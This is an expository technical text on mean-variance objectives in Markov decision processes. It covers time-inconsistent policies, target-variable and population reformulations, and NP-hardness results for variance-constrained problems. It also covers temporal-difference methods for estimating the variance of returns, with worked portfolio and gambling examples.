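Björk and Murgoci's (2008) lecture slides, *A Theory of Time Inconsistent Optimal Control*, list three possible responses to time inconsistency. The easy one is to dismiss the problem as silly. The second is to solve the problem as it looks at the start and ignore the agent's later objections. The third is to treat the agent's successive selves as players in a game. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) had already described the last two for people whose way of discounting the future makes them change their minds. They can bind themselves to their original plan or look for "the best plan among those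 that [they] will actually follow".

A precommitted policy is the one that scores best at the start, and the agent follows it to the end without reconsidering. Under an equilibrium policy, no later self of the agent gains by deviating alone. An agent can also re-optimize myopically, which means that at each step it finds the best plan from there and takes the first action, without foreseeing that it will change its plan again.

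In the two-step example, the precommitted agent gambles for every λ, and above 2 it refuses the extra reward after good luck. To find the equilibrium, start with the second step, where the agent always takes the extra reward. The agent in the first step foresees this, so it compares a gamble that scores 1.5 − 0.25λ with a certain 0, and stops once λ exceeds 6. The re-optimizing agent always gambles, because it expects to refuse the extra reward if it is lucky, but it never does refuse. The scores, judged from the start, are:

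| λ | Precommitted | Equilibrium | Re-optimizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Some authors call the equilibrium policy "time-consistent" or "dynamically optimal", but Menoncin and Vigna use "dynamically optimal" for an approach separate from both precommitment and equilibrium.

### For and against precommitment

No policy scores higher than the precommitted one when evaluated from the start, which is a strong argument for precommitment when that evaluation is the one that matters. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a fund manager who can rebalance during the year but cares about the mean and variance of the whole year's result. Cong and Oosterlee (2016) consider precommitment a good fit for pension plans. It also suits a designer who trains a policy, freezes it and judges it by many complete runs, because the policy is not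 re-optimized during a run.

The objection to precommitment is that an agent experiences a single run, not the average of many. As Cong and Oosterlee recount, Basak and Chabakauri observed that a real investor is soon on only one of the many possible paths, and may then have a reason to abandon the plan. Unless something enforces the plan, its high score is fictitious. Precommitment also makes an agent's actions depend on its starting point, so two agents in the same state, with the same reward so far and the same λ, may act differently. A controller that runs indefinitely may have no natural starting point.

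Re-optimizing needs no enforcement, but the agent bases its choices on future actions it will not take. At λ = 8 it ends up scoring −0.5, although stopping would have scored 0. An agent that replans at every step with a variance penalty behaves this way unless its designer prevents it.

### For and against equilibrium

An equilibrium policy needs no enforcement, and the agent correctly predicts its own behavior. *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation* (Basak and Chabakauri, 2010) used dynamic programming to derive such a policy for investors. Earlier work had found only precommitted or myopic solutions.

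With a constant λ, an equilibrium policy can ignore the reward collected so far, because a fixed sum adds the same amount to the score of every option. In a small MDP, the agent can compute the policy backwards. For each state, it keeps the mean and variance of the reward still to come, given the actions already fixed for later steps. It then picks the action with the highest mean minus λ times variance, updates both numbers and moves one step back. *A theory of Markovian time-inconsistent stochastic control in discrete time* (Björk and Murgoci, 2014) extends the Bellman equation to a system of equations that does this for a general class of problems.

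With finitely many states, actions and steps, this procedure always produces an equilibrium. Existence is harder to prove in general, and Björk and Murgoci left the question open. *Existence of Markov equilibrium control in discrete time* (Bayraktar and Han, 2023) gives sufficient conditions, mainly that costs have a lower bound and that the probabilities of the next state change continuously with the action. There can also be several equilibria with different scores, for example when a later self is indifferent between two actions but an earlier self is not.

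Continuous time needs a different definition of equilibrium, because a self that controls only a single instant cannot affect the outcome. *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* lets the deviation last for a short time h, divides the resulting loss by h and requires that the limit not be negative as h shrinks to zero. This definition is slightly weaker than the one for discrete time, because the limit can be zero even if the agent has not found a maximum. Learning an equilibrium is also harder. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (Huang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) points out that the usual proof, which relies on each update improving the policy, no longer works.

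The main objection to the equilibrium agent is its lower score. At λ = 8 in the two-step example, it accepts 0, although gambling would always give it at least 1. This is partly because the variance penalty ranks a certain 0 above an even chance of 1 or 2, but the precommitted agent avoids this outcome under the same penalty.

### An investor who changes her mind

The two-step example depends on throwing a reward away, but time inconsistency can also arise without this monotonicity problem, as a portfolio example shows. An investor has 1,000 dollars, two periods and λ = 0.005. Cash earns no interest, and a risky asset either gains 30% or loses 20% in each period, with equal probability.

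Under the formulas in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023), the precommitted investor puts 83.20 dollars into the asset in the first period. In the second, she invests 64 dollars after a gain and 96 after a loss. This brings the possible results closer together, and she ends with 1,012.16 dollars after one gain and one loss, in either order.

If she reconsiders after the first period, she wants to invest 80 dollars whether she gained or lost. After a gain, she no longer has a reason to invest less to keep her result close to what it would have been after a loss. The equilibrium investor invests 80 dollars in both periods. Compared with holding cash, the precommitted plan scores 4.08 higher, the equilibrium plan 4.00 higher, and re-optimizing just under 4.00 higher.

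None of these plans discards any money. The best result under the precommitted plan is 36 dollars above the mean, far below the 1/(2λ) = 100 dollars at which the classical score starts to fall. The monotone criterion therefore leads to the same plan and the same change of mind.

The differences are small here but grow with the number of periods. Let h be the square of the asset's mean gain divided by its standard deviation, which is 0.04 in the example. Over N periods, the improvement on holding only safe assets is

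((1 + h)ᴺ − 1)/(4λ) for the precommitted policy and Nh/(4λ) for the equilibrium.

The improvement from precommitment thus grows like compound interest at 4% per period, while the equilibrium investor's improvement grows like simple interest at the same rate. The equilibrium investor gets 83% of the precommitted improvement over 10 periods, but only 33% over 50.

Björk and Murgoci's slides show that, in a continuous-time version of this problem, the equilibrium policy is also the best policy for an ordinary problem that penalizes the variance of each small step. In the example, an investor who penalized the variance of each period's gain separately would also choose 80 dollars each time. Avoiding inconsistency in this model therefore means no longer trying to offset early luck with later decisions.

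Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a control problem in which an equilibrium can be worse than doing nothing by any amount. The controller minimizes the sum of its squared corrections plus the square of the system's mean final position. The system starts at zero and is moved by random shocks with a mean of zero. If the controller does nothing, the total is zero, because the shocks cancel out on average. But after each shock, the expected final position is no longer zero, so in equilibrium the controller makes a correction at the next step. The resulting total is proportional to the variance of the shocks, so it has no upper limit. This objective has no variance penalty, but it includes the squared mean that also appears in the formula for variance.

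### Holding the target fixed

To compute a precommitted policy, the designer can replace the unknown mean with a fixed number y, the target variable. As the discussion of quadratic utility showed, the score E[X] − λVar(X) of a return X is the maximum over y of E[X − λ(X − y)²], reached at y = E[X]. Maximizing the score over policies therefore means maximizing over both the policy and y. Since the order of the two maximizations doesn't matter, the designer can find the best policy for each y and then choose the best y.

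For a fixed y, the squared mean is gone. What remains is the expected value of a known function of the final return, but that function is not a sum of separate rewards. The agent therefore needs an augmented state, which consists of the ordinary state s and the reward w collected so far. Without discounting, the recursion starts at the final step T with

V_T(s, w) = w − λ(w − y)²

and continues with

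Vₜ(s, w) = max over actions of E[Vₜ₊₁(s′, w + R)].

With the augmented state, the problem is an ordinary MDP, and Bellman's principle holds. The state space is larger, though, since the same ordinary state can occur with many different totals. In the two-step example, the precommitted plan needs the augmented state because the ordinary state after the gamble is the same whether the agent won or lost. An agent that sees only the ordinary state can't treat the two cases differently.

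With λ = 4, three targets in that example lead to different policies:

| Target y | Best policy for this target | Mean return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stop at once | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Gamble, take the extra 1 only after bad luck | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | Gamble, always take the extra 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each policy's mean equals its target, but only y = 1 gives the highest score. An algorithm that alternates between finding the best policy for y and setting y to that policy's mean could stop at any of the three. Xia and Yu use such an algorithm and prove that it reaches a local optimum, which is global under a further condition.

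The fixed target also explains why the agent changes its mind. With y = 1, the lucky agent gets 1 − 4(1 − 1)² = 1 for refusing the extra reward and 2 − 4(2 − 1)² = −2 for taking it, so it refuses. An agent that applies the original mean-variance objective again after the gamble in effect resets y to the mean of its own branch. If it takes the reward, that mean is 2 and the penalty is zero.

A designer can therefore enforce the precommitted plan by giving the agent a fixed y and an ordinary reward based on y. Menoncin and Vigna see targets as useful in practice for pension savers, who may find it easier to choose a final target than a coefficient of risk aversion.

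### Li and Ng's embedding

Finance researchers reached essentially the same solution by a different method. According to *A Geometric Approach to Multiperiod Mean Variance Optimization*, some early authors reported enormous difficulties with the multi-period problem. In *Optimal Dynamic Portfolio Selection*, Li and Ng (2000) found an explicit solution by embedding the problem in a family of easier ones, in which the investor maximizes a weighted combination of E[X] and −E[X²]. Both terms are expectations, so dynamic programming applies.

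Expanding the square shows the connection to the target variable:

X − λ(X − y)² = (1 + 2λy)X − λX² − λy².

The last term is constant for a fixed y, so each target corresponds to one member of Li and Ng's family, with a weight of 1 + 2λy on the mean and λ on the second moment. A policy that is best for the original problem is also best for the member whose y equals that policy's mean. The converse is false. In the table for λ = 4, the policies for y = 0 and y = 1.5 solve their own auxiliary problems but not the original one.

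The portfolio problem has a simple solution because the best policy for each target y is linear in wealth. The amount the investor puts in the risky asset is proportional to the gap between her wealth and the quadratic's peak at y + 1/(2λ). Without interest, her expected final wealth is a weighted average of her initial wealth and this peak, so setting y equal to her expected final wealth gives one linear equation in y. In the example with 1,000 dollars, the solution is y = 1,008.16, with the peak at 1,108.16. Most MDPs have no such formula. Xia and Yu's method also works for queues and inventories, and it reproduces Li and Ng's result for portfolios.

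### Distributions as states

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz restore Bellman's principle without introducing a target. They use the probability distribution of the investor's wealth as the state, instead of the wealth itself. An action is now a rule that specifies what to do at every level of wealth. The current distribution and the rule determine the next distribution, so the new problem is deterministic. The mean and variance of final wealth are both functions of the final distribution, so dynamic programming can work backwards from there.

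In the two-step example, the state after the gamble is a distribution with probability one half at 0 and one half at 1. With λ above 2, the best rule adds 1 at 0 and nothing at 1, which moves all the probability to 1. This rule is a single action that covers both branches, so the product of their means is no longer a problem. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call their model the population version and suggest thinking of a large population of agents whose wealth follows the distribution.

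If the starting wealth is known, the result is the precommitted policy, with the same score. In the portfolio example, the second-period peak in the population version is again 1,108.16, which is 104 dollars above the population's mean wealth of 1,004.16. The re-optimizing investor instead adds the 104 dollars to her own wealth. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz therefore call the policy time-consistent within the enlarged model. They do not apply the term to equilibrium policies, because these are not optimal at the start. A planner responsible for the whole population has no reason to change the plan, but an individual who has just made a gain still does, unless she also cares about how her result compares with those she might have had.

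In the population version, the agent needs a decision rule for every possible distribution of wealth. If wealth can take 1,000 values, each distribution consists of 999 independent numbers that can vary continuously. Xia and Yu call this version computationally intractable for this reason. The augmented state with a fixed target adds only one number, the reward so far, although the designer has to repeat the calculation for different targets. The population version is easier in special cases. In the control problem with shocks, for example, if the shocks and the starting position are normally distributed and the decision rules are linear, the position stays normally distributed, so its mean and variance are enough to describe the state.

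## How hard variance-constrained problems are to solve

An augmented state makes it possible to compute the best policy, but not always in a reasonable time. Mannor and Tsitsiklis study the problem's computational complexity for tasks with a fixed number of steps T and finitely many states, actions and rewards. Given such a task and two numbers m and v, they ask whether any policy produces a return with mean at least m and variance at most v.

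Without the constraint on variance, the problem is easy. Dynamic programming finds the highest mean with one short calculation for each step, state, action and possible next state, so doubling the number of states at most quadruples the work. Adding the constraint makes the problem NP-hard, and most experts believe that no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

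### NP-hardness and the size of numbers

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to take far longer. For example, a computer can quickly check a completed timetable for clashes but may need much longer to construct one without any. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

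Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. This is the P versus NP question, which was still open in November 2026, according to *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Another post there, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), gives two informal reasons to expect that no such algorithm exists: many people have looked for a fast algorithm for one of these problems without success, and a single success would make every problem in NP easy.

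Some NP-hard problems are difficult only when their numbers are very large. The length of an input depends on how many digits its numbers have. An algorithm is pseudopolynomial if its running time is polynomial in the numbers themselves, so one more digit in every reward can multiply the running time by ten or more. Such an algorithm may be practical for rewards of a few dollars but not for rewards with fifty digits. A strongly NP-hard problem remains NP-hard even when all its numbers are small, so it has no pseudopolynomial algorithm unless P equals NP.

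### Splitting numbers into two equal sums

One can prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast algorithm for it would also quickly solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use the partition problem, which asks whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. For example, the list 3, 1, 2 can be split this way because 3 = 1 + 2.

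The reduction turns any such list of numbers into an MDP. With probability one half, the run ends at once with a return of 0. Otherwise, the agent passes through one state for each number, where it chooses to gain or lose that number. The question is whether any policy has zero variance.

Since half of all runs return 0, the variance is zero only if the other half return 0 too. For the list 3, 1, 2, the agent can gain 3, lose 1 and lose 2, so every run returns 0. For 3, 1, 1, the closest totals to zero are 1 and −1, so the lowest possible variance is 0.25. An algorithm that could quickly tell whether a task allows zero variance would therefore solve the partition problem just as quickly. The argument holds whether or not the agent can randomize or remember its past.

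Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2013) point out in *Algorithmic aspects of mean–variance optimization in Markov decision processes*, the journal version of the same work, that the problem stays hard even when all rewards are positive. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step shifts all returns equally and leaves the variance unchanged.

The same MDP shows that the penalized objective is also hard to optimize. If the agent's gains and losses add up to D, its return is 0 or D with equal probability, and its score is D/2 − λD²/4. With λ above 2, this is negative for every nonzero integer D. So the best score is 0 if the list can be split evenly and negative if it cannot.

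### Policies that see only the time and the state

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem is strongly NP-hard for agents that cannot see the reward they have collected. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether setting each variable in a formula to true or false can make every clause true. Each clause has three parts, such as "x or y or not-z".

In the corresponding MDP, the process first picks a clause at random. The agent picks one of the clause's three literals and receives 1 if the variable appears plainly or −1 if it is negated. The process then moves to a state for that variable, where the agent chooses either "true", with a reward of −1, or "false", with a reward of 1. The return is 0 exactly when the chosen literal is true. The run also has a small chance of ending immediately with a return of 0, so the variance is zero only if all returns are 0.

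Suppose the clauses are "x or y or z" and "not-x or not-y or not-z". The agent can make x true and y false. In the first clause it picks x and receives 1, then −1, for a return of 0. In the second it picks not-y and receives −1, then 1, which also gives a return of 0.

The construction works because the agent, in the state for x, cannot tell which clause it came from. It has to treat x the same way every time, so its policy amounts to a consistent assignment. An agent that knew its reward so far could cancel it and get a return of 0 for any formula, satisfiable or not. Restricting what the agent sees thus makes the best policy both worse and harder to find. Every reward in this MDP is 1, 0 or −1, so the difficulty does not come from large numbers.

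### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not by itself imply exponential running time, because many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. The main reason to expect exponential time is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0. The MDP just described has only n + m + 2 states for a formula with n variables and m clauses. The hypothesis therefore implies that, for policies that depend only on the time and the state, the running time grows exponentially with the number of states.

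In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm for 3-SAT whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. The theorems of Mannor and Tsitsiklis still hold, since they depend only on P versus NP, but the exponential lower bound is no longer supported.

It may still be true. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow notes that a false hypothesis can have true consequences. He also notes that the new algorithm does not improve on existing ones for Subset Sum, a more general version of the partition problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best algorithms for Subset Sum still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers. The refutation also has no practical use so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input that fits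 into a computer's memory.

In *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022) study tasks without a fixed length, where a run ends when the agent reaches a target state and rewards are non-negative integers. They prove that deciding whether the best penalized score reaches a given value is EXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either, whether or not P equals NP.

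Their algorithm may need exponential memory, but it terminates even though the agent can take arbitrarily long to reach the target, because the agent has to track its total reward only up to a certain bound. Above that bound, the return is already so far above the mean that more reward lowers the score, so the best policy is to reach the target with as little additional reward as possible.

### What memory and randomness buy

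The highest mean an agent can achieve under a variance cap depends on what information it can use to choose actions. Knowing the reward so far can help, as in the two-step gamble. Mannor and Tsitsiklis compare agents that know the reward so far with agents that remember the full history.

In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's example, the process passes through one of two states at random, with no reward and no choice in either, and then reaches a third state where the agent picks an action. The earlier state has no effect on what follows, but the agent can still benefit from remembering it, by taking the riskier action only after one of the two states, as if it had tossed a coin. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that a randomized policy based only on the time, the state and the reward so far can match any other policy, so an agent that can randomize gains nothing from remembering the rest of the history.

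Randomizing can also help under a cap, as the workshop showed. To find the best mixture in a simpler case, suppose that one action always gives 0 and another gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1. Under a variance cap of 0.5, an agent that must settle on one action can only take the first, and earns nothing. If it takes the second action with probability p, its mean is p and its variance is

p + p(1 − p) = 2p − p².

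The variance reaches the cap at p = 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293, so the agent can earn 0.293 on average.

### Policies that no penalty selects

Raising λ until the variance meets the cap does not lead to the mixture in the last example, because randomizing never helps under a penalty. The mixture's score is

p − λ(2p − p²) = (1 − 2λ)p + λp².

Because the coefficient of p² is positive, the score is a convex function of p, so its maximum is always at p = 0 or p = 1. The agent takes the second action when λ is below 1 and the first when λ is above 1. The variance of the best policy therefore drops directly from 1 to 0 as λ rises past 1.

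Penalties can also miss policies that involve no randomness. Piribauer and colleagues give an example with four actions, one of which is not optimal for any λ. In the workshop, slow running has a mean of 28 and no variance, and fast running has a mean of 31 and a variance of 81. The same problem arises if there is also a medium speed with a mean of 29 and a variance of 28. Slow running beats it whenever λ is above 1/28, or about 0.036, and fast running beats it whenever λ is below 2/53, or about 0.038. Together, these ranges cover every λ, so the medium speed is never optimal under a penalty. Yet it is the best policy under a variance cap of 28. A mixture of slow and fast running with the same variance earns only 28.96 on average.

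### Linear programs over means and second moments

Mannor and Tsitsiklis avoid this problem by working with the second moment E[G²] instead of the variance. In the example with two actions, the mean and second moment are (0, 0) for the first action and (1, 2) for the second. Choosing the second action with probability p gives (p, 2p), which lies on the line segment between the two points. The variance of the mixture, 2p − p², follows a curve because variance subtracts the square of the mean.

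The same is true in general. Let z(s, w) be the probability that a run ends in state s with return w. Then

E[G] = Σ w·z(s, w) and E[G²] = Σ w²·z(s, w),

where both sums run over all final states and returns. These expressions are linear in the probabilities. The probabilities themselves only have to satisfy linear equations, which ensure that whatever enters an augmented state also leaves it, and they cannot be negative. The attainable pairs of mean and second moment therefore form a polygon, the two-dimensional case of what mathematicians call a polyhedron. The attainable pairs of mean and variance form a bent version of that polygon, which need not be convex.

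Linear programming finds the best point in a region defined by linear constraints in polynomial time. If the designer fixes the mean at exactly m, a variance of at most v means a second moment of at most v + m². This constraint is linear, so a linear program can determine whether a policy with mean m and variance at most v exists.

The size of the program depends on how many totals are possible. If rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, the total after T steps is one of at most 2KT + 1 values, and each state needs a separate copy for each value. The program's size is polynomial in K but not in the number of digits of K, so the method is pseudopolynomial. If rewards are not whole numbers, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

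The original question requires only that the mean be at least m. When the mean is free to vary, the cap on variance is no longer a linear condition, and a single linear program is not enough. Mannor and Tsitsiklis get an approximate answer by dividing the possible means into narrow intervals. For each interval they

- find the lowest second moment with a linear program, and
- subtract the square of the interval's upper end, which slightly underestimates the variance.

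The algorithm then takes the lowest result among the intervals that reach m or more. If the intervals are narrow enough, the answer is at most the true minimum variance for a floor of m, and at least the true minimum for a slightly lower floor minus a small error. The number of intervals grows with K²T² divided by the permitted error. If the rewards are not whole numbers, the algorithm first rounds each one down to a multiple of a small unit, which changes the total by at most T units.

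A solution to the linear program also gives a policy. The journal version explains that each corner of the set of possible probabilities corresponds to a deterministic policy, so the agent can write the solution as a weighted average of corners and pick one of their policies at random, using the weights as probabilities.

### What remained unsolved

This approximation allows error in the floor as well as in the variance. If a slightly lower required mean allows a much lower variance, the computed variance may be far below anything attainable at m itself. Mannor and Tsitsiklis could not find a pseudopolynomial algorithm that computes, exactly or even to within a fixed error, either the lowest variance for a given floor or the highest mean under a given variance cap.

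Mannor and Tsitsiklis could not find even a pseudopolynomial algorithm for minimizing the variance when the mean does not matter. The exception is checking whether the variance can be exactly zero. The agent then has to guarantee a particular total reward, and a computer can check each candidate total by treating the task as a game against an opponent who controls all the random events. The highest possible variance is easier to compute than the lowest because the variance is a concave function on the polygon of achievable means and second moments. A search for the maximum therefore cannot get stuck on a lower peak, but a search for the minimum may face many local minima.

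They also left open whether the problem remains hard for MDPs with special structure, such as bandit problems, in which the agent chooses at each step which of several independent processes to advance.

### An algorithm that alternates between target and policy

Xia and Yu address the penalized objective instead of the cap. Their two-level algorithm uses the target y from the previous section. The inner level holds y fixed and finds the best policy by dynamic programming on the augmented state, while the outer level adjusts y.

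For each policy, the score with a fixed target y is a parabola in y. It equals the true score at its peak, where y is the policy's mean, and is λd² lower at a distance d from the peak. A finite task has finitely many deterministic policies, so the best score at each y is the highest of finitely many parabolas. As y varies, this best score can have several peaks, separated by kinks where the best policy changes.

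The algorithm starts with any policy and sets y to its mean. It finds the best policy for that y, sets y to the new policy's mean, and repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing. Each change raises the true score, so the process must stop. If it stops at a kink, where two policies are equally good for the current y, the algorithm switches to the other policy and continues. Xia and Yu prove that the final y is a local optimum and that mixing in a small enough probability of any other policy does not improve the result.

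This is a weak guarantee. In the two-step gamble with λ = 4, stopping at once scores 0, while gambling and taking the extra reward only after bad luck scores 1. An agent that follows the better policy with probability δ and otherwise stops at once scores δ − 4δ(1 − δ), which is negative for any δ between 0 and 0.75. The algorithm can therefore get stuck at the worse policy. So can the gradient methods that learning agents use, because they improve a policy in small steps.

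The algorithm always finds the global optimum if two conditions hold, because the curve then has a single peak. First, states and actions must be real numbers that form convex sets, meaning that any value between two permitted values is also permitted. Second, the next state and the reward must both be linear in the current state and action, apart from random factors. A task with a few separate actions, such as the workshop, does not meet these conditions.

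Xia and Yu tested the algorithm on three tasks. The portfolio task, which comes from Li and Ng, has four periods, three risky assets and one safe asset, and it meets both conditions. The algorithm reached y = 10.1 from each of five starting values between 2 and 20, which matches the known formula. Since y is also the expected final wealth, an investor who starts with 1 expects to have about ten times as much after four periods. Such a high return is possible only because the model sets no limit on borrowing.

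In the queueing task, the agent decides how fast to process incoming work and is penalized for both processing and backlog. The algorithm found the global optimum every time, but the test was easy. The backlog started between 4 and 6 units and could change by at most one unit in each of the four steps, so it could never go below zero or above the capacity of 10. The limits that would have made the system nonlinear therefore never took effect.

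The inventory task was harder. A shop with space for 10 items places orders over 10 periods, while demand varies randomly between 0 and 10. Xia and Yu ran the algorithm from five starting values of y. With an initial stock of up to 4 items, it always found the global optimum. With 5 or more, it sometimes stopped at a local optimum, though the scores were close to the best. The variance penalty was severe. With λ = 2, any return more than 0.25 above the mean lowers the score, while the standard deviation under the best policies was between 8 and 12. Starting with a full shop gave a higher mean than starting with an empty one (74.0 against 54.4) but a much lower score (−189.3 against −80.3). The test therefore shows more about how well the algorithm reduces variance than about how well it trades variance against the mean.

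To find the global optimum for comparison, Xia and Yu tried every y from −300 to 400 in steps of 0.1. If y differs from its best value by d, the best policy for that y scores at most λd² less than the global optimum, because the optimal policy's score is a parabola in y that falls by exactly that amount. Some y on their grid is within 0.05 of the best one, so the loss is at most 0.005. With whole-number rewards, the penalized problem therefore has a pseudopolynomial approximation with a fixed error bound, which Mannor and Tsitsiklis could not find for the problem with a cap on variance.

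### Hard cases and ordinary tasks

NP-hardness concerns how running time grows with input size on the most difficult inputs, so it does not show that a typical task is difficult. The partition problem is hard only when its numbers have many digits, and few designers need rewards that precise. In the inventory task, the total always lies between −300 and 400, so there are at most 7,711 combinations of stock and total at each step, which a computer can go through in moments.

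Some questions about variance are easy even in the worst case. Piribauer and colleagues show how to find, among all policies with the highest possible mean, one with the lowest variance in polynomial time. They first remove every action that would reduce the mean. After that, the expected future reward μ(s) from each state s is the same under every remaining policy. The variance then becomes a sum of ordinary costs, with a cost of

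(R + μ(s′) − μ(s))²

for receiving reward R and moving from s to s′. Dynamic programming works again because the means of the different branches no longer depend on the agent's choices. The resulting policy needs neither memory nor randomness. In the original workshop, where both speeds had a mean of 28, this method would choose slow running. It cannot give up any mean to reduce variance, however, so at the higher price for fast work it would choose fast running regardless of the risk.

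The successful tests also do not show that typical tasks are easy, because all three were small and their designers knew the transition probabilities. Many reinforcement learning tasks have far too many states to list, even before tracking the reward so far multiplies that number. Most learning agents also see only the current state. For them, the worst case stays hard even when rewards are small, since the 3-SAT construction needs no reward larger than 1. A designer can remove the restriction to the current state by also showing the agent the reward so far.

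## Estimating the variance of returns from experience

Estimating the variance of a fixed policy's returns is only a little harder than estimating their mean, even though finding the best policy under a variance constraint is NP-hard. The obvious method is to run the policy many times from the same state and compute the sample variance of the returns. This requires many complete runs for every state of interest. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, the standard way to estimate mean returns, can also estimate the variance, and it updates its estimates after single steps.

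### Learning the mean

Let J(s) be the mean return from state s under the fixed policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation

J(s) = E[R + γJ(S′)],

where R is the next reward and S′ the next state. A TD learner keeps an estimate of J for each state. After each step, it computes the TD error

δ = R + γJ(S′) − J(s)

and adds αδ to its estimate of J(s), where α is a small step size. A positive error means that the step went better than the estimates predicted.

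Suppose a process has one state and pays 0 or 2 dollars at each step with equal probability, independently of earlier steps. With γ = 0.9, the mean return solves J = 1 + 0.9J, so J = 10. A learner that starts at J = 0 with α = 0.1 and receives 2 dollars has an error of 2 and raises its estimate to 0.2. Over many steps, the estimate approaches 10, and it settles there if α shrinks at a suitable rate.

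*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when a simulator can supply a new step from every state on request, no method needs substantially fewer samples than TD learning in the worst case.

### Two recursions for the variance

The return from s is G = R + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next state. Squaring gives

G² = R² + 2γRG′ + γ²G′².

Once S′ is known, the size of R carries no further information about later rewards, so J(S′) can replace G′ in the middle term when taking the average. The second moment M(s) = E[G²] therefore satisfies

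M(s) = E[R² + 2γRJ(S′) + γ²M(S′)],

and the variance is σ²(s) = M(s) − J(s)². This is a Bellman equation with a different reward, R² + 2γRJ(S′), and a different discount factor, γ². In the example, M = 2 + 18 + 0.81M, so M = 20/0.19 = 105.26 and the variance is 5.26.

Sobel's 1982 paper derived this system for discounted tasks, along with an equation for the variance itself. Substituting σ² + J² for M gives

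σ²(s) = E[(R + γJ(S′))²] − J(s)² + γ²E[σ²(S′)].

The first two terms are the variance of R + γJ(S′), whose mean is J(s). They therefore equal the average squared TD error, and the equation becomes

σ²(s) = E[δ² + γ²σ²(S′)].

In the example, δ is R − 1, which is always 1 or −1. The variance is therefore 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, as before.

Both recursions give the variance of the reward still to come from s. The variance of the total return is σ² at the starting state or, if the starting state is random, the average of σ² over the starting states plus the variance of J across them.

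### When the estimated mean is wrong

The two recursions agree when J is exact, but a learner has only an estimate of it. In the example, different estimates of the mean lead to these variances:

| Estimated mean | Variance from the second moment | Variance from the direct recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 6.31 | 5.264 |
| 10 (correct) | 5.26 | 5.263 |
| 10.1 | 4.20 | 5.264 |
| 10.5 | −0.25 | 5.276 |

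Overestimating the mean by 1% lowers the second-moment estimate of the variance by a fifth, and overestimating it by 5% makes the estimate negative. An error of e in the mean raises M by about 9.5e but raises J² by about 20e, so M − J² falls by more than 10e. In the direct recursion, the same error shifts every δ by −0.1e. Since the correct δ averages zero, the average of δ² rises by only 0.01e².

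The second-moment method is more sensitive to errors in the mean when returns are large. If both rewards were 100 dollars higher, the true variance would not change, but overestimating the mean by 0.1 would give a variance estimate of about −101. The direct recursion would still give 5.264.

The direct recursion is this accurate only if the errors in J are unrelated to luck. Consider the workshop's fast policy at the price of 22 dollars, where the variance is 81. Suppose the learner values a working machine at 21 dollars instead of 20. This error occurs only in lucky runs, where it makes a positive δ larger. If the estimate for the starting state is still correct, at 31, the direct recursion gives a variance of 89.9 and the second-moment method gives 100.8. If the error has also spread to the starting state, raising its value to 31.45, the two methods give 89.7 and 72.7, which are about equally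 far from 81.

### Linear features

A table of estimates is impractical when there are too many states to visit. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2013) therefore describes each state by a list of numbers, called features, and estimates both J and M as weighted sums of these features. It estimates M rather than σ² because the equations for J and M are jointly linear in J and M, whereas the variance equation contains the square of J.

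One of their two algorithms extends TD(0), the one-step version of TD learning. At the end of each run, it adjusts the weights for J using the ordinary TD errors and the weights for M using the errors in the second-moment recursion. The other extends least-squares TD (LSTD). It averages products of features and rewards over all runs and solves the resulting linear equations, so it needs no step size.

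Both algorithms converge with probability one under these conditions:

- from every state, the policy has some chance of finishing the run within as many steps as there are states;
- every state has a positive probability of a visit;
- no feature is a linear combination of the others;
- for TD(0), the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares do not.

The proof uses the fact that J affects M but M does not affect J. With enough weight on errors in J, each application of the two recursions, followed by a projection onto the features, multiplies the distance between any two sets of estimates by at most some β < 1. The estimates therefore converge to a single limit. This limit need not be the true J and M, since the features may be unable to represent them. Its distance from the true values is at most 1/(1 − β) times that of the best approximation, which is a weak guarantee when β is close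 to 1. *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2016) extends the results to discounted tasks.

Because the algorithms approximate J and M separately, the estimate of M can fall below the estimate of J squared, which makes the estimated variance negative. Tamar and colleagues show this on a chain of 30 states in which every step costs 1 and the process moves towards the end with probability 0.7 and back otherwise. They fitted a straight line to J and a quadratic curve to M, and the estimated variance was negative in the last two states. The true variance in the last state is only about 13, while M exceeds 5,000 at the other end of the chain, so a slight misfit is enough to make the estimate negative.

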